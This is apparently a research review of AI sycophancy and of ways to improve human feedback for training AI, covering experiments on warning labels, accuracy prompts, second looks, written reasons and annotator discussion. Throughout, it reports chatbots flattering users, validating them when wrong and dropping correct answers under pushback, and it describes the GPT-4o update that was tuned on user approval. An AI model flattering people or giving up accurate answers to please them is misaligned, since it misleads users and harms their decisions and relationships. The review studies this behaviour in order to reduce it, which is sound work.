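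The sycophantic AI also made people more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the research in *Science*, covering three experiments with 2,405 people, and again found that a single conversation can reduce willingness to make amends.

#### Choosing an assistant

People also tend to choose a sycophantic assistant when they can compare it with others. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 500 Americans each described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three assistants. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their reasoning. The assistants had only letters for names and appeared in random order.

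When asked which of the three assistants they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Participants who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that theirs had given the most objective advice.

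Participants' choices seem to reflect how much they liked the assistant, which suggests that the wording of a feedback question matters. When asked "Which assistant would you like to keep talking to?", many people reported how comfortable they felt. Asking how useful the advice was might have produced a more even split, though the study didn't test that.

However, asking about objectivity may not be enough. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, Rathje and colleagues found that people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. People can therefore think hard about accuracy and still pick an agreeable answer if it seems fair to them.

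#### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy first and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They instructed one version to be mildly sycophantic and another to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the ordinary version no special instructions.

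The researchers first measured how well each version held on to correct answers by asking it factual questions and then repeatedly challenging it with a wrong alternative. The objective version ended with the correct answer on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary one on 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one on 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. On questions without such pressure, all four did about equally well.

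Two hundred people then discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the ordinary one.

These people discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual test, so they did not knowingly choose wrong answers over right ones. The objective version may also have been rated lower partly for its tone, since its instructions changed both how often it disagreed and how it expressed disagreement. If tone was the main problem, a developer could fix it by making the model more gracious, without asking more of raters.

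The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. In another experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic. They also seemed less keen to use it again, although that difference was not significant by the usual standard. The experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to supporting public policies. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

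This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies in which people liked sycophancy, because the comparisons were different. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI about as approving as commercial models with a less approving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more approving one. Together with the results for the four versions that Naveed and Fain tested, these findings suggest that people like about as much agreement as assistants already give them. User feedback might then do little to push models towards greater flattery, but it would still work against a developer's attempts to make them more candid. The kind of task probably matters too, since flattery is more welcome when people want advice about a quarrel with a friend than about a decision on shares.

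#### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user approval misleading a company is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. OpenAI had rewarded thumbs-up clicks in training. By its account, some expert testers felt that the update's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage.

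The testers' vague unease turned out to be the better guide, though this is only one episode and a few uneasy experts will sometimes be wrong. The testers' job was to judge the model, whereas the users were getting help from it, and prompting users to deliberate would not have removed that difference. Developers therefore have a reason to collect some judgments from people with no stake in the conversation, even when clicks from users are far more plentiful.

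### A trial of warning labels

If people don't notice that a chatbot is flattering them, telling them might help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, with 2,610 people who had been in a dispute with someone they knew. Each participant discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

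The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions, which differed only in the banner above the chat:

- No label.
- A basic label: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A sycophancy label, which said that the chatbot was AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- An impact label, which repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

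Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how much they thought they had been in the right and whether they intended to repair the relationship. The table gives the effect of each stronger label as Cohen's d, the difference from the unlabelled group divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | not significant | −0.14 |
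| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06, not significant | −0.01, not significant |

The basic label, the kind that recent legislative proposals have focused on, had no significant effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably change what they thought of their own behaviour or what they planned to do about it.

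The trial doesn't prove that the labels had no influence on people's views of themselves. The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 wouldn't matter. For feeling in the right, the 95% confidence interval for the impact label ran from −0.20 to +0.02, so a reduction slightly larger than 0.15 remains possible. The result for repairing the relationship is firmer, since the interval for the impact label rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

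#### The quality rating as feedback

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly wanted to protect users, so the last two rows of the table are disappointing for them. For AI feedback, the quality rating is the most relevant result, because a person who clicks a thumbs-up or prefers one answer to another is recording an opinion of the answer. Training uses that opinion regardless of what the person later does about the quarrel. A warning label could therefore improve the data users supply even if it fails to protect them.

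The impact label had a small effect on quality ratings (d = −0.14). A randomly chosen person who saw the label would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. In the earlier live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised quality ratings by 0.46 points, or about 0.33 standard deviations, using a standard deviation of about 1.4 estimated from the margin of error. The new trial used a similar set-up, so the impact label, the strongest one, probably cancelled less than half of sycophancy's advantage.

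A bigger problem is that every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose that, without a label, people would give the flattering chatbot 5.5 for quality and a candid one 5.0. If a label lowers only the flattering chatbot's score, to 5.3, it has improved the ratings. If it also lowers the candid chatbot's score, to 4.8, people are just rating both chatbots lower, and the flattering one is still half a point ahead. The trial can't distinguish these cases because it didn't also put the labels above conversations with a candid chatbot.

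Paid raters often compare two answers from the same model, so a banner about the chatbot applies equally to both. It gives raters no reason to prefer either answer unless it also helps them notice which one is flattering. It might be more useful to ask raters to find the user's main assumption and say which answer deals with it better.

The labels also did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. In the study where people chose between three assistants, feeling understood was one of the main reasons they gave for choosing the sycophantic one. The labels may therefore do little to change which assistant people prefer, even if people trust the sycophantic one less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through such feelings, while warnings change only people's considered opinions. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew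 it was insincere.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a different reason why a warning might add little. In their experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together rather than reinforcing those leanings, as if participants expected some flattery and allowed for it. On this view, a warning gives experienced users information they already have. It might do more for people who are new to AI, and the chatbot's moderating effect was weaker among participants who used AI less often.

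### Other warnings and lessons

Little other research has examined warnings about sycophancy in particular. Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warning labels in political discussions with AI. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic answers produced. This agrees with the larger trial on how flattery influences users, but it doesn't show how users would have rated the answers.

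Other researchers have tried teaching people about AI's mistakes in general. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a suggested solution from ChatGPT. Half the suggestions were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a short introduction.

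Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also accepted fewer of the correct ones, 63.2% against 80.9%, a statistically significant difference. Their d′, which measures how well people tell true from false, was about 0.37, compared with about 0.73 in the control group. The text seems to have made students more distrustful of ChatGPT without helping them recognize when it was wrong.

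There were too few students for the apparent fall in d′ to be reliable. The researchers also excluded five people who read the longer text in under 30 seconds, which removed hasty readers from only one group. This exclusion would normally make a lesson look better, so it is unlikely to explain the poor result.

Similarly, students who spent longer on suggestions accepted fewer of them, whether the suggestions were wrong or correct. They may have slowed down because they already had doubts, so the correlations don't show what effect making students wait would have.

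Puppart and Aru cite three experiments with more encouraging results. In one, a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data made people rely less on its mistakes. In the other two, a five-minute text and a reminder to verify the AI's information each made people less likely to accept bad advice and less likely to reject good advice. The first warning told people when the AI was likely to be wrong, which is more useful than telling them that it is sometimes wrong.

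An AI-literacy intervention described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also improved how students regulated their use of AI in a science task. This is only indirect evidence about feedback, because regulating one's use of AI is different from judging which of two answers is better.

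## Accuracy prompts and second looks given to moderators and annotators

In the most direct experiment, researchers would ask people to compare AI answers, show an accuracy prompt to a randomly chosen half of the people, and count how often each group picked the better answer. A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no such trial, but an older one, or one published only in a journal, may exist.

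In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), the study closest in setting to AI feedback, 30 crowdworkers judged the fairness of short texts in a task modelled on RLHF. They also had to say which parts of their own background seemed relevant, highlight the words that had influenced them and explain their reasoning. Many slowed down, considered other people's perspectives and acknowledged the limits of their own, and some changed their minds. But there were no correct answers to check their judgments against, and no comparison group judged the texts without reflecting, so we can't tell whether the judgments improved. The process was also slow, with two rounds of judgments and an introductory exercise taking an average of 32 minutes.

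The other evidence comes from people doing related work, mostly on tasks that do have right answers. Their judgments often improved when they thought more, but usually for reasons that a brief reminder wouldn't reproduce.

### Moderators who keep seeing the same falsehoods

People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This could be a problem for content moderators, who review the same false claims over and over. It could also affect raters, because a model may make the same mistake in hundreds of answers.

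*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 moderators at TaskUs, a company that reviews content for large technology firms. The moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during a work shift. They first rated how interesting they found 16 COVID-19 headlines, half of which were false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

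The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Repetition raised the headlines' accuracy ratings by 0.10 points on a six-point scale, a small effect next to the 0.66-point difference between the ratings of true and false headlines. The rise was about the same for true and false headlines, so repetition did not make the moderators noticeably worse at telling them apart.

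In a second trial, with 239 other moderators, a randomly chosen group rated the accuracy of the first 16 headlines instead of how interesting they were. Among those who rated interest, repetition made false headlines seem 0.09 points more accurate. Rating accuracy at the start reduced this effect by 0.15 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28), enough to cancel it.

One reason for caution about the second trial is that 50 of the 289 moderators who began it dropped out, and the survey software didn't record which group they were in. Of those who finished, 105 were in the accuracy group and 134 were in the other. If each person had an equal chance of being in either group, a split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 7% of the time, so the accuracy task may have driven more people away. But Lin and colleagues found nearly the same effect in general samples of 997 Indians and 1,184 Filipinos,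 where they saw no sign of uneven dropout.

#### A different task

The prompt in this trial was much stronger than those in the sharing experiments, which typically asked people about one unrelated headline. These moderators judged the accuracy of every headline they would later see again. For a rater, the equivalent would be replacing "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer is more accurate?" on every comparison. Lin and colleagues suggest asking moderators about accuracy occasionally, but their trial didn't test whether occasional questions would be enough.

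The trial also measured what the moderators believed a few minutes later. It did not measure how well they did their job, including how many harmful posts they caught or how many harmless ones they removed.

The planned analysis of the prompt covered only false headlines. If rating accuracy also cancelled the boost that repetition gives to true headlines, the moderators would have become less trusting of familiar headlines in general, without getting better at telling true ones from false ones. That could still help a rater in the common situation where one answer repeats a familiar myth, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, and the other gives a correction the rater has never read. Removing the advantage that the myth gets from repetition would make the rater more likely to choose the correction.

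### Judging a claim and reading a warning

A large review helps show which part of the moderators' task mattered. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations.

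The size of the effect depended heavily on what people did when they first saw a statement:

| Condition | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Only read or heard the statement | 0.47 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| Judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| Had a warning beforehand that some statements might be false | 0.34 |
| Had no such warning | 0.44 |

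The difference between judging truth and doing an unrelated task was large and statistically reliable. Warnings made no significant difference once Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. Warnings given just before the final test made no significant difference either.

These comparisons are mostly between different studies, so some other feature of the studies that used warnings could have hidden a benefit. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a warning did weaken the effect when people were otherwise only reading. They suggest that a warning adds little for people who already have to judge each statement. Many raters are in a similar position, since their instructions usually mention accuracy.

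Still, the pattern is consistent with the trial of warning labels on a flattering chatbot, in which general warnings mainly changed people's opinion of the chatbot. A person has to consider a claim to answer "Is this claim true?", but can read "some of these claims may be false" and go on reading as before.

Information about particular statements also helped. When studies gave people some sign that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, repeating the statement made it slightly less believable on average. Developers can seldom give raters such signs because they usually don't know in advance which claims are false.

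Judging whether a claim is true seems to protect people from the repetition effect for only about two days, so a rater who checked a claim on Monday might find it more convincing by Thursday. The effect was also somewhat larger in studies that kept each statement on screen for more than five seconds than in those that let people set their own pace. This difference was weaker under different assumptions about missing data, but it is a reason to doubt that a forced pause helps by itself, since a rater may spend the pause becoming more familiar with a false claim.

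### A second look at an earlier answer

A second look requires more of people than a reminder does. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested second looks with paid annotators in India, about 10 to 15 for each of three tasks. The annotators answered each item once, then saw it again in a second round with either their own earlier answer or another annotator's, which they could keep or change.

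In the first task, they read 908 film reviews and estimated each review's rating from 1 to 10. In the second, they saw 709 maths questions, each with a selected answer that might be wrong, and picked which of four explanations best matched that answer. The third had 250 questions about the order of events in a passage.

| Task | First round | Second round | Net reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
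| Film ratings (mean squared error) | 2.431 | 1.997 | 17.8% |
| Maths explanations (share correct) | 83.0% | 88.0% | 29% |
| Order of events (share correct) | 38.2% | 40.0% | 3% |

The maths result is impressive for such a simple measure, with a net fall of nearly three in ten mistakes. The film result is more modest than 17.8% sounds, because that figure refers to squared error. The typical error, found by taking square roots, fell from about 1.56 rating points to 1.41.

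In the third task, annotators corrected very few of their mistakes, even though they got most of the questions wrong and so had far more to correct than in the maths task. A second look may catch slips by people who can do a task but do little for people who can't. However, the tasks also differed in format, because the third required a written answer, which an AI model marked, while the maths task offered four options.

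#### What the second look added

The experiment doesn't establish that looking at the earlier answer caused the gains, because Tao and colleagues had no comparison group that answered the same items again without seeing an earlier answer.

Chance changes can't explain the maths gain, so something must have improved the second answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people's judgments do vary when they repeat comparisons, but a person who gets 83% of questions right and answers them all again with the same skill should still get about 83% right.

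The gain may come from practice, since the annotators had already worked through a long set of similar questions, or from extra time, since each question was considered twice. It may also come from information from other people. It is unclear from the paper whether its averages for humans include only people who revised their own answers or also people who revised someone else's. If they include both, part of the gain may come from seeing a colleague's reasoning, which is a form of discussion.

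For the film ratings, there is a further possibility that involves no detection of errors at all. Suppose an annotator first guesses 6, thinks 8 on a fresh reading, and settles on 7. Averaging two guesses tends to reduce error because their separate mistakes partly cancel. If each guess is right on average and has a mean squared error of E, and the errors of the two guesses have a correlation of r, the average of the guesses has a mean squared error of

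E × (1 + r) / 2

With r = 0.64, the average of the two impressions has an error of 0.82 × E, a fall of 18%. If people's first and second impressions were that strongly correlated, averaging them would produce the entire gain. A developer could get the same benefit by collecting two ratings some days apart and averaging them.

The wording of the task may also matter. The published instructions for the second round describe the earlier answer as "another annotator's" and ask people to agree or disagree with it. An annotator who didn't recognise the answer as their own had no reason to defend it out of pride. Raters who know they are reviewing their own choices might defend them more.

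Tao and colleagues ran the missing comparison for AI models, between seeing the first answer and just trying again. On the maths task, none of the five main models did significantly better when it saw its first answer, and on the film ratings all five did worse. A gentler instruction, to revise only after finding a specific error, led to far fewer changes and reduced some of the harm. Most of the models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones, and nobody tried the gentler wording on people. That wording is still a sensible precaution for human raters, because being asked to reconsider can sound like a hint that the first answer was wrong.

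### Haste on the first attempt

In an earlier experiment, *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) included the comparison group that the annotator study lacked. They recruited 1,635 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether headlines were accurate. One group had seven seconds to answer, about the average time it takes to read a headline, while remembering a pattern of dots. These workers then saw the headline again and gave a final answer with no time limit. The other group answered once, also with no time limit.

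People believed fewer false headlines in their final answers than in their rushed ones, while their belief in true headlines hardly changed. This improvement in discernment adds to the evidence that time pressure harms judgment. But it probably came mostly from removing the pressure, so it is little evidence that slowing down helps people who already take their time. The professional raters whom He and colleagues timed, for example, spent nearly a minute on a typical comparison.

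A second look also recovered only part of the discernment lost by rushing. For politically neutral headlines, rushed answers trailed single unhurried answers by 0.61 on the statistical model's log-odds scale, and final answers still trailed them by 0.23, so the second look made up about three-fifths of the loss. Final answers were also worse than unhurried ones for political headlines that went against a person's own side, but not for headlines that favoured it.

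The likely reason is that people stuck to their first answer more than they should have. If raters do the same, a developer would do better to get a careful judgment the first time than to let raters rush and then ask them to check. A second look would then make most sense for selected items, such as comparisons where raters disagree.

Bago and colleagues also tested the common worry that people use deliberation to find reasons for believing what suits them. They found that people favoured their own political side as much in their final answers as in their rushed ones. This is moderately good news for AI feedback, since it suggests that asking raters to think won't make them more attached to agreeable answers. But thinking longer didn't reduce the bias either, so it may not stop raters from rewarding flattery because they like it.

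### Looking at the right things

A prompt can change what people pay attention to and still leave their judgments roughly as accurate as before. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found this in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, when they asked Mechanical Turk workers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020.

Without help, 390 workers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. They paid most attention to grammar, spelling and style, which GPT-3 already handled well. One worker explained that AI usually has terrible grammar.

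The researchers then gave other workers one of three short lessons, with 390 workers per lesson. The first was a set of instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. It resembles an accuracy prompt, since it redirects attention without supplying facts. The second was three practice texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess. The third used pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-3, again with answers and explanations.

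| Lesson | Correct | Answers marked "definitely" | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | $1.25 |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% | $1.25 |
| Practice texts | 55% | 65% | $1.75 |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the practice texts produced a significant improvement, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, articles or recipes taken separately. The practice texts also changed what people looked at. In samples of workers' explanations, the share of comments about content rose from about 25% to 50%, while comments about form fell from 47% to 33%. Confidence rose much more than accuracy did, which would be a drawback in any system that gives more weight to confident ratings.

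The raters probably could not do the task, because by 2021 a text of a hundred words or so may have had few signs left that an ordinary reader could use to identify its author, however carefully they read. Raters can often do the different task of spotting a false claim or an evasive answer. But when the fault is subtle, the experiment suggests that a prompt should not be judged by whether raters talk more about accuracy afterwards. Longer training might help more than a few examples.

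Clark and colleagues also tried a more demanding exercise, in which workers rewrote the text to make it seem more human. They had to abandon it because fewer than 30% of workers stayed to the end and they rejected more than half of the work they received. A deliberation prompt that works well on volunteers in a laboratory may also fail on a platform where people can leave for an easier job.

Smaller demands are easier to impose but seem to achieve less. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. They were right 68% of the time when they had to correct the labels and 66% when they didn't (p = 0.028). People with a more favourable attitude to AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Raters with that attitude may likewise be too lenient when they judge fluent answers.

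Annotators' opinions on a topic can also distort their work. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, proposed measuring this by comparing crowdworkers' opinions on a topic with the labels they give to statements about it. In 2019, the same researchers found that workers with strong opinions produce biased labels, according to *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023). Workers were more likely to call a statement neutral when they agreed with it.

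A reminder about personal bias might help here, because these workers understand the statements and only need to set their own views aside. But a statement they agree with may look neutral to them. A rater who shares a user's politics could similarly mistake a sycophantic answer for a fair summary.

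## Written reasons and discussion among annotators

Having to write down a reason, or defend it to someone else, might expose a mistake like that. Developers already ask many raters to explain their choices, but there is little evidence that explaining improves those choices. There is somewhat better evidence that discussion does, at least on questions with a right answer, but discussion takes far more time.

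### Reasons in preference datasets

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) describes a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons from Nvidia. Most pairs of answers had three to five raters. The raters scored both answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, said which was better and by how much, and wrote a justification. Nvidia asked them to give most weight to whether an answer followed the user's instructions, then to correctness, and less to formatting and clarity.

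The shop owner's newsletter would have been hard to judge, because the congratulation follows the owner's instructions but the correction is accurate. The guidelines favour answers that push back on a false premise, but they treat this as part of correctness, which they rank second.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's next dataset, which has more than 40,000 comparisons. Raters had to justify each choice in one or two sentences, with a total of 10 to 50 words. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of the annotations in Meta's Community Alignment dataset include an explanation.

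Developers can use such explanations to filter out raters whose reasons are empty or don't fit the answers. Some reasons are easier to check than others. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a sample justification that an answer used capital letters when the user had asked for lower case, which anyone can confirm. Another sample is that the better answer gives additional information, which a rater could write about almost any longer answer.

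If filtering by reasons improved a dataset, that would show that the filter had removed bad judgments, not that writing reasons had improved anyone's judgment. In any case, the Nvidia teams describe filtering by raters' scores rather than their reasons. They kept the three most similar scores for each pair of answers and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. In HelpSteer2, this and the removal of near-ties raised a measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but removing disagreements always raises agreement.

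Raters' written reasons might also be useful as training data, but the first test was discouraging. A reward model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 out of 100 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the same kind of model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. Both models learned from choices by raters who had written reasons, so the comparison can't show whether writing them improved those choices. To test that, a developer would have to randomly assign which raters write reasons.

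### Isolating the effect of writing

In Fazio's randomized news experiment, people who explained how they knew a headline was true or false became more selective about what they would share. But when Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked for reasons, part of the change was that people became stricter overall.

The closest work on annotation concerns search engines. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) proposed that people who judge whether a web page is relevant to a search should give a rationale for every judgment. According to *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), the annotators highlighted text in the page, and a second worker reviewed and corrected it.

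Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues later analyzed 10,000 judgments from Mechanical Turk in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020). They report that judgments with rationales were more reliable, and that providing a rationale added almost no time once workers had some experience of the task.

This is the most encouraging evidence for requiring reasons, but judgments can become more reliable in several ways. Having to find a supporting passage may make people read the page properly. The extra work may also put off careless workers, and a second worker's corrections bring in another person's judgment. Only the first would mean that giving a reason improved the annotator's own thinking.

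Highlighting a passage also differs from writing a general explanation because it sends the annotator back to the text. Raters of AI answers could similarly mark the sentence that contains an error, which would be harder to fake than a remark about clarity. Marking sentences would not help when the problem is something the answer leaves out.

### Explaining a choice they didn't make

Even a detailed reason may have little to do with why a rater chose an answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this with a method psychologists first used with photographs of faces. In that earlier work, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly switched the chosen one before asking for an explanation. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

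Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each person saw 20 pairs of short AI answers from the HH-RLHF dataset, with the two answers side by side, and picked the better one in each pair. After each of ten of these choices, a new page showed one answer alone, described it as the one the person had selected, and asked for a justification. Four of the ten pages actually showed the answer the person had rejected.

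In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%, 95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), the participant wrote a justification without objecting. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. The answers were at most 500 characters long, so participants hadn't just lost track of a long document.

One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

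Some people probably noticed swaps without reporting them. Nine of those who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justifications fitted the answer the person had originally chosen. Paid workers may assume that an odd page is a software fault, or not want to delay their payment by complaining. Wu argues that whether people noticed doesn't matter to a developer if they didn't object, because the resulting label is equally bad.

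In the experiment, people wrote plausible reasons for choices they hadn't made. Their justifications after unnoticed swaps were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a reviewer shouldn't treat a fluent justification as proof that the rater chose carefully. This doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, or even that any are, because rating systems normally record the choice before the rater explains it and don't secretly swap the answers.

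Many of the preferences may also have been weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. People might object more often if someone swapped an answer they felt strongly about.

People can also be unaware of what influenced them. Wu describes an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%, even though they had to justify their choices. This gap may come from position bias, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers, and the raters' justifications would be a poor way to tell which.

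Explaining a choice might also make people stick to it. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face as their choice later favoured that face. If explaining contributes to this, developers who want raters to reconsider a choice should ask them to do so before asking for reasons. Keeping both answers on screen would also help raters check the answer they are defending.

#### Criteria before the choice

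Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. A rater who has written "the sums must be right" might find it harder to pick a congratulatory answer just because it sounds friendlier. Raters should probably state their criteria before reading the answers, since many seem to settle on a favourite partway through.

Criteria set in advance don't guarantee better judgments, though. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* put legal documents in the intended order less often when they used a detailed rubric than when they compared two versions. An experiment could randomly assign raters to state their criteria before seeing the answers, give reasons after choosing, or do neither, and then count how often each group picked a faulty answer.

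### When reasons change nothing or do harm

Giving reasons first hardly affected people's opinions in a large British experiment. For *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, Blumenau surveyed 3,010 people in January 2022 and 2,545 of them again that May and June. A random half had to give reasons before stating their position on issues such as the minimum wage and the top rate of income tax. They typically wrote 15 to 22 words and spent a median of 69 seconds on each issue before giving their opinion, compared with 6 seconds for the others.

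The extra minute didn't make their opinions steadier. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was only 0.007 higher among those who gave reasons (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.049). This group was also no less polarized. Their views on different issues were slightly more consistently left-wing or right-wing, but this result did not recur among 1,438 new participants.

Questions of political opinion have no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. Its result is more relevant to questions of value in AI feedback, such as how blunt an assistant should be. It offers little support for the idea that writing reasons gives raters more settled preferences on such questions. But Blumenau asked people for reasons that supported their own view, which invites them to defend it. Asking for the best argument against their view might have more effect.

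Blumenau contrasts these findings with psychological studies in which analysing reasons did change people's choices, sometimes for the worse. In the best-known example, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. A common explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words.

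Raters could make the same mistake, since it is easier to point to an answer's length or headings than to explain why it seems evasive. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off. If a form had required a specific reason, they might have struggled to give one and dropped the objection. The jam study was small, and expert opinion is only a rough standard for taste, so the study is mainly a warning about judgments of style. Having to explain an arithmetic error is less likely to mislead a rater.

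### What discussion adds

Schaekermann and colleagues tested discussion with 316 Mechanical Turk workers on two tasks. In one, workers decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, which is partly a matter of interpretation. In the other, they decided whether a sentence expressed a particular relation, such as a person having lived in a certain place. Official guidelines settled the right answer for 25 of the 40 sentences in this second task.

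Workers first labelled ten items alone. The researchers then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each disputed item in writing over two sessions. Each worker then privately gave a final answer or called the case "irresolvable". For comparison, 26 other workers saw how their group had voted and reconsidered without discussion, and 24 reconsidered without seeing the votes.

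On the sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed them scored significantly higher than workers had on their first attempts, and higher than both comparison groups. Neither comparison group improved significantly. This suggests that the arguments helped, and that neither a second attempt nor learning that others disagreed was enough.

The comparison groups were small, however, and the calculation left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The benefit also looks modest across a whole dataset. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, calculated from the published data that accuracy on 21 of the sentences rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. These figures understate the effect on disputed items because they include some answers with too little disagreement to need discussion.

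#### Which disagreements people can settle

Groups were less likely to agree when their members thought a case was subjective, the definition was vague or the evidence pointed both ways. When groups did agree on a sentence with a known answer, they were more likely to be wrong if members thought the case needed an expert. This makes sense, because discussion can spread knowledge within a group but can't supply facts that no member knows, such as the safe dose of a medicine.

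Groups were more likely to be right when members blamed the dispute on missing context. The guidelines told workers not to guess at anything beyond the sentence, so a colleague could point out when someone had. Discussion corrects this kind of mistake well. In the newsletter example, one rater who did the sum could quickly convince the others.

Agreement doesn't prove that a question has a right answer, though. Groups resolved disputes about sarcasm at least as readily as disputes about the sentences, once the researchers accounted for the reasons members gave for disagreeing and other features of the groups. If three raters agree about tone after a discussion, it may be only because one of them argued well.

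The procedure also took each worker about an hour for ten items, split into four sessions of about 15 minutes. The professional raters whom He and colleagues timed typically made a comparison in under a minute. More than a fifth of the workers dropped out before the end, and the researchers had to exclude 110 of the 418 groups because too few members remained active or the dissenter had left.

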